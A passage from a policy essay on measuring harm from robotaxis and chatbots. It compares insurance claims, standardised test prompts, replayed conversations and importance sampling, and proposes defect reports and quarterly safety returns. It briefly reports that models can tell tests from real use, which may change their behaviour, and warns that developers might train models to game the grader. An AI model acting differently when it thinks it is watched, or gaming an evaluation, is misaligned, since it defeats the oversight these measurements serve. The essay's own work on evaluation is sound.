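|---|---|---|---|
| Claims for property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Claims for injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

The reductions were 86% and 90% against drivers of recent car models, which have more safety equipment. The injury figure is based on two claims. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the Poisson limits put the reduction between 72% and 99%, still a large improvement.

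Liability claims mostly concern crashes for which Waymo might be to blame, so they measure something narrower than a count of all crashes. Using them avoids having to judge which bumps a human driver would have reported, so it is reassuring that the results agree with the crash studies. But Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage, and its employees co-wrote the study. The study also compared Waymo with human drivers, not with other robotaxi companies. An insurer that covered several fleets could rank them if it had enough claims.

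In July 2026 NAMIC, a trade association of US insurers, said insurers still needed "credible claims data" before they could price automated miles differently from human ones. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) lists the missing data as the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and the cost of repairs. Credible claims data for chatbots is much further off. A parent who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a dose may never connect it with the child's illness, and even a parent who does may have no policy to claim on. Claims data would probably be useful first for agents that handle payments, because the customer notices the loss and can put a price on it.

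### Giving every system the same test

A standardised test gives every model the same prompts, which removes the differences in exposure, capture and case mix. It can also be run before anyone uses the model. But a model that does better on the test may not do less harm in use.

Williams and colleagues checked this with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They used results from the four models above to predict whether each of nine kinds of disallowed output would become more or less common with the next release. They also tried a second method: taking real conversations with the previous model, removing everything after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply.

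| Method | Right about the direction, all changes | Right, where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging Prompts | 16 of 27 | 7 of 13 |
| Replayed conversations | 20 of 27 | 12 of 13 |

For the larger changes, the difficult prompts gave the right result in 7 of 13 cases, little better than a coin toss. Three of the other six cases were ties on extremism, because no model gave an unsafe answer to any of those prompts. Without the ties, the prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases. Some changes also looked larger on the difficult prompts than they were in real use. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate on self-harm prompts fell by 72% (from 4.7% to 1.3%), while the rate in real use fell by only 26%.

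Models can often tell a test from real use, which may change how they behave. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. But replays were not reliably accurate. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall, and the replays underestimated how often one fault occurred by a factor of 21.

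Outsiders can also replay conversations if they have access to them. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share their chats, and compared the results with real use. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the models' ranking on the public conversations had a correlation of 0.57 with their ranking in real use, so the two only partly matched. Errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, which the old chats hardly cover.

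They then ran 10,000 of the prompts through 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as the judge. This is the closest yet to a comparison of rival developers on ordinary use. Of the 55 pairs of models also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, 53 were ranked in the same order by both tests. But agreement between two tests is weaker evidence than agreement with real use, which OpenAI can't check for its rivals' models because it has no access to their logs. Sheahan and Carroll also warn that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge hardly changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

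Neither tests nor samples will catch the rarest harms through volume alone. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that some prompts produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. It proposes *importance sampling*, in which a deliberately unsafe model produces the harmful answers and the evaluator corrects for how much less likely the real model is to give them. If the unsafe model gives a certain answer one time in ten, and the real model is a thousand times less likely to give it, the estimate is one in 10,000. The method works only if the unsafe model fails in the same ways as the real one.

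### A two-part design

A regulator could combine these methods by following the vaccine system and imposing two separate duties:

| | Defect reports | Safety returns |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Developers must; users, customers and researchers may | Every developer above a set size, with or without incidents |
| What they contain | An account of any harm, near miss or strange behaviour that may point to a fault, with the version and preserved logs | Exposure for a few named uses, sampled rates for a few harmful outputs, and counts of a few severe outcomes, all by version |
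| When | Within days, even if incomplete | Every three months, after checks |
| Definitions | Broad, and open to new kinds of fault | Narrow, identical for everyone, and fixed for years at a time |
| Who sees them | Investigators, in confidence; other developers receive the lessons | The public sees the rates; only the regulator sees the exposure |

The returns resemble the monthly mileage that IIHS wants from every robotaxi fleet. Their list of uses might begin with medicines, suicide and payments.

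Each part would also help the other. When the father's log arrives, an investigator confirms that Alder drops the unit and asks both companies to search a month of logs for dosing questions that give a weight in pounds. If Alder got 900 of 1,000 wrong and Birch got 5 of 1,000 wrong, the regulator could demand a repair and compare the two fairly on that one harm, much as the 1999 reports led to studies that measured the risk. Investigators could also use a jump in a sampled rate to decide where to look, even if nobody had complained.

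The returns would cost money. Models can grade 100,000 conversations cheaply, but people must check some of the results. If a reviewer takes five minutes over each conversation, 2,000 checks take about 170 hours for each developer each quarter. Auditors would also cost money. Developers would have to keep some logs for longer than is best for privacy, and each update to the fixed definitions would require a period of double reporting. Developers might also train their models to score well with the grader, which is a reason to keep some of its test cases secret. The returns would not cover private use of open-weight models.

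Companies are likely to object that usage data is commercially sensitive. The number of people who ask a chatbot about medicines, or the number of payments an agent makes, could help a rival decide where to compete. This is a fair reason to keep exposure figures confidential, but it does little to justify not collecting them. RotaShield's manufacturer told CDC how many doses it had distributed, and CDC published the total within weeks. A regulator could reveal less by publishing exposure figures in broad bands or after a year's delay.

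Sampled rates avoid much of the problem, because a company can report 30 harmful outputs in 100,000 sampled conversations without revealing whether it had a million conversations that month or a billion. The regulator would need the total only to estimate how many people a harm affects. A company that still refused to publish its rate would be protecting its safety record, and customers have a stronger claim to know that record than to know the company's sales.
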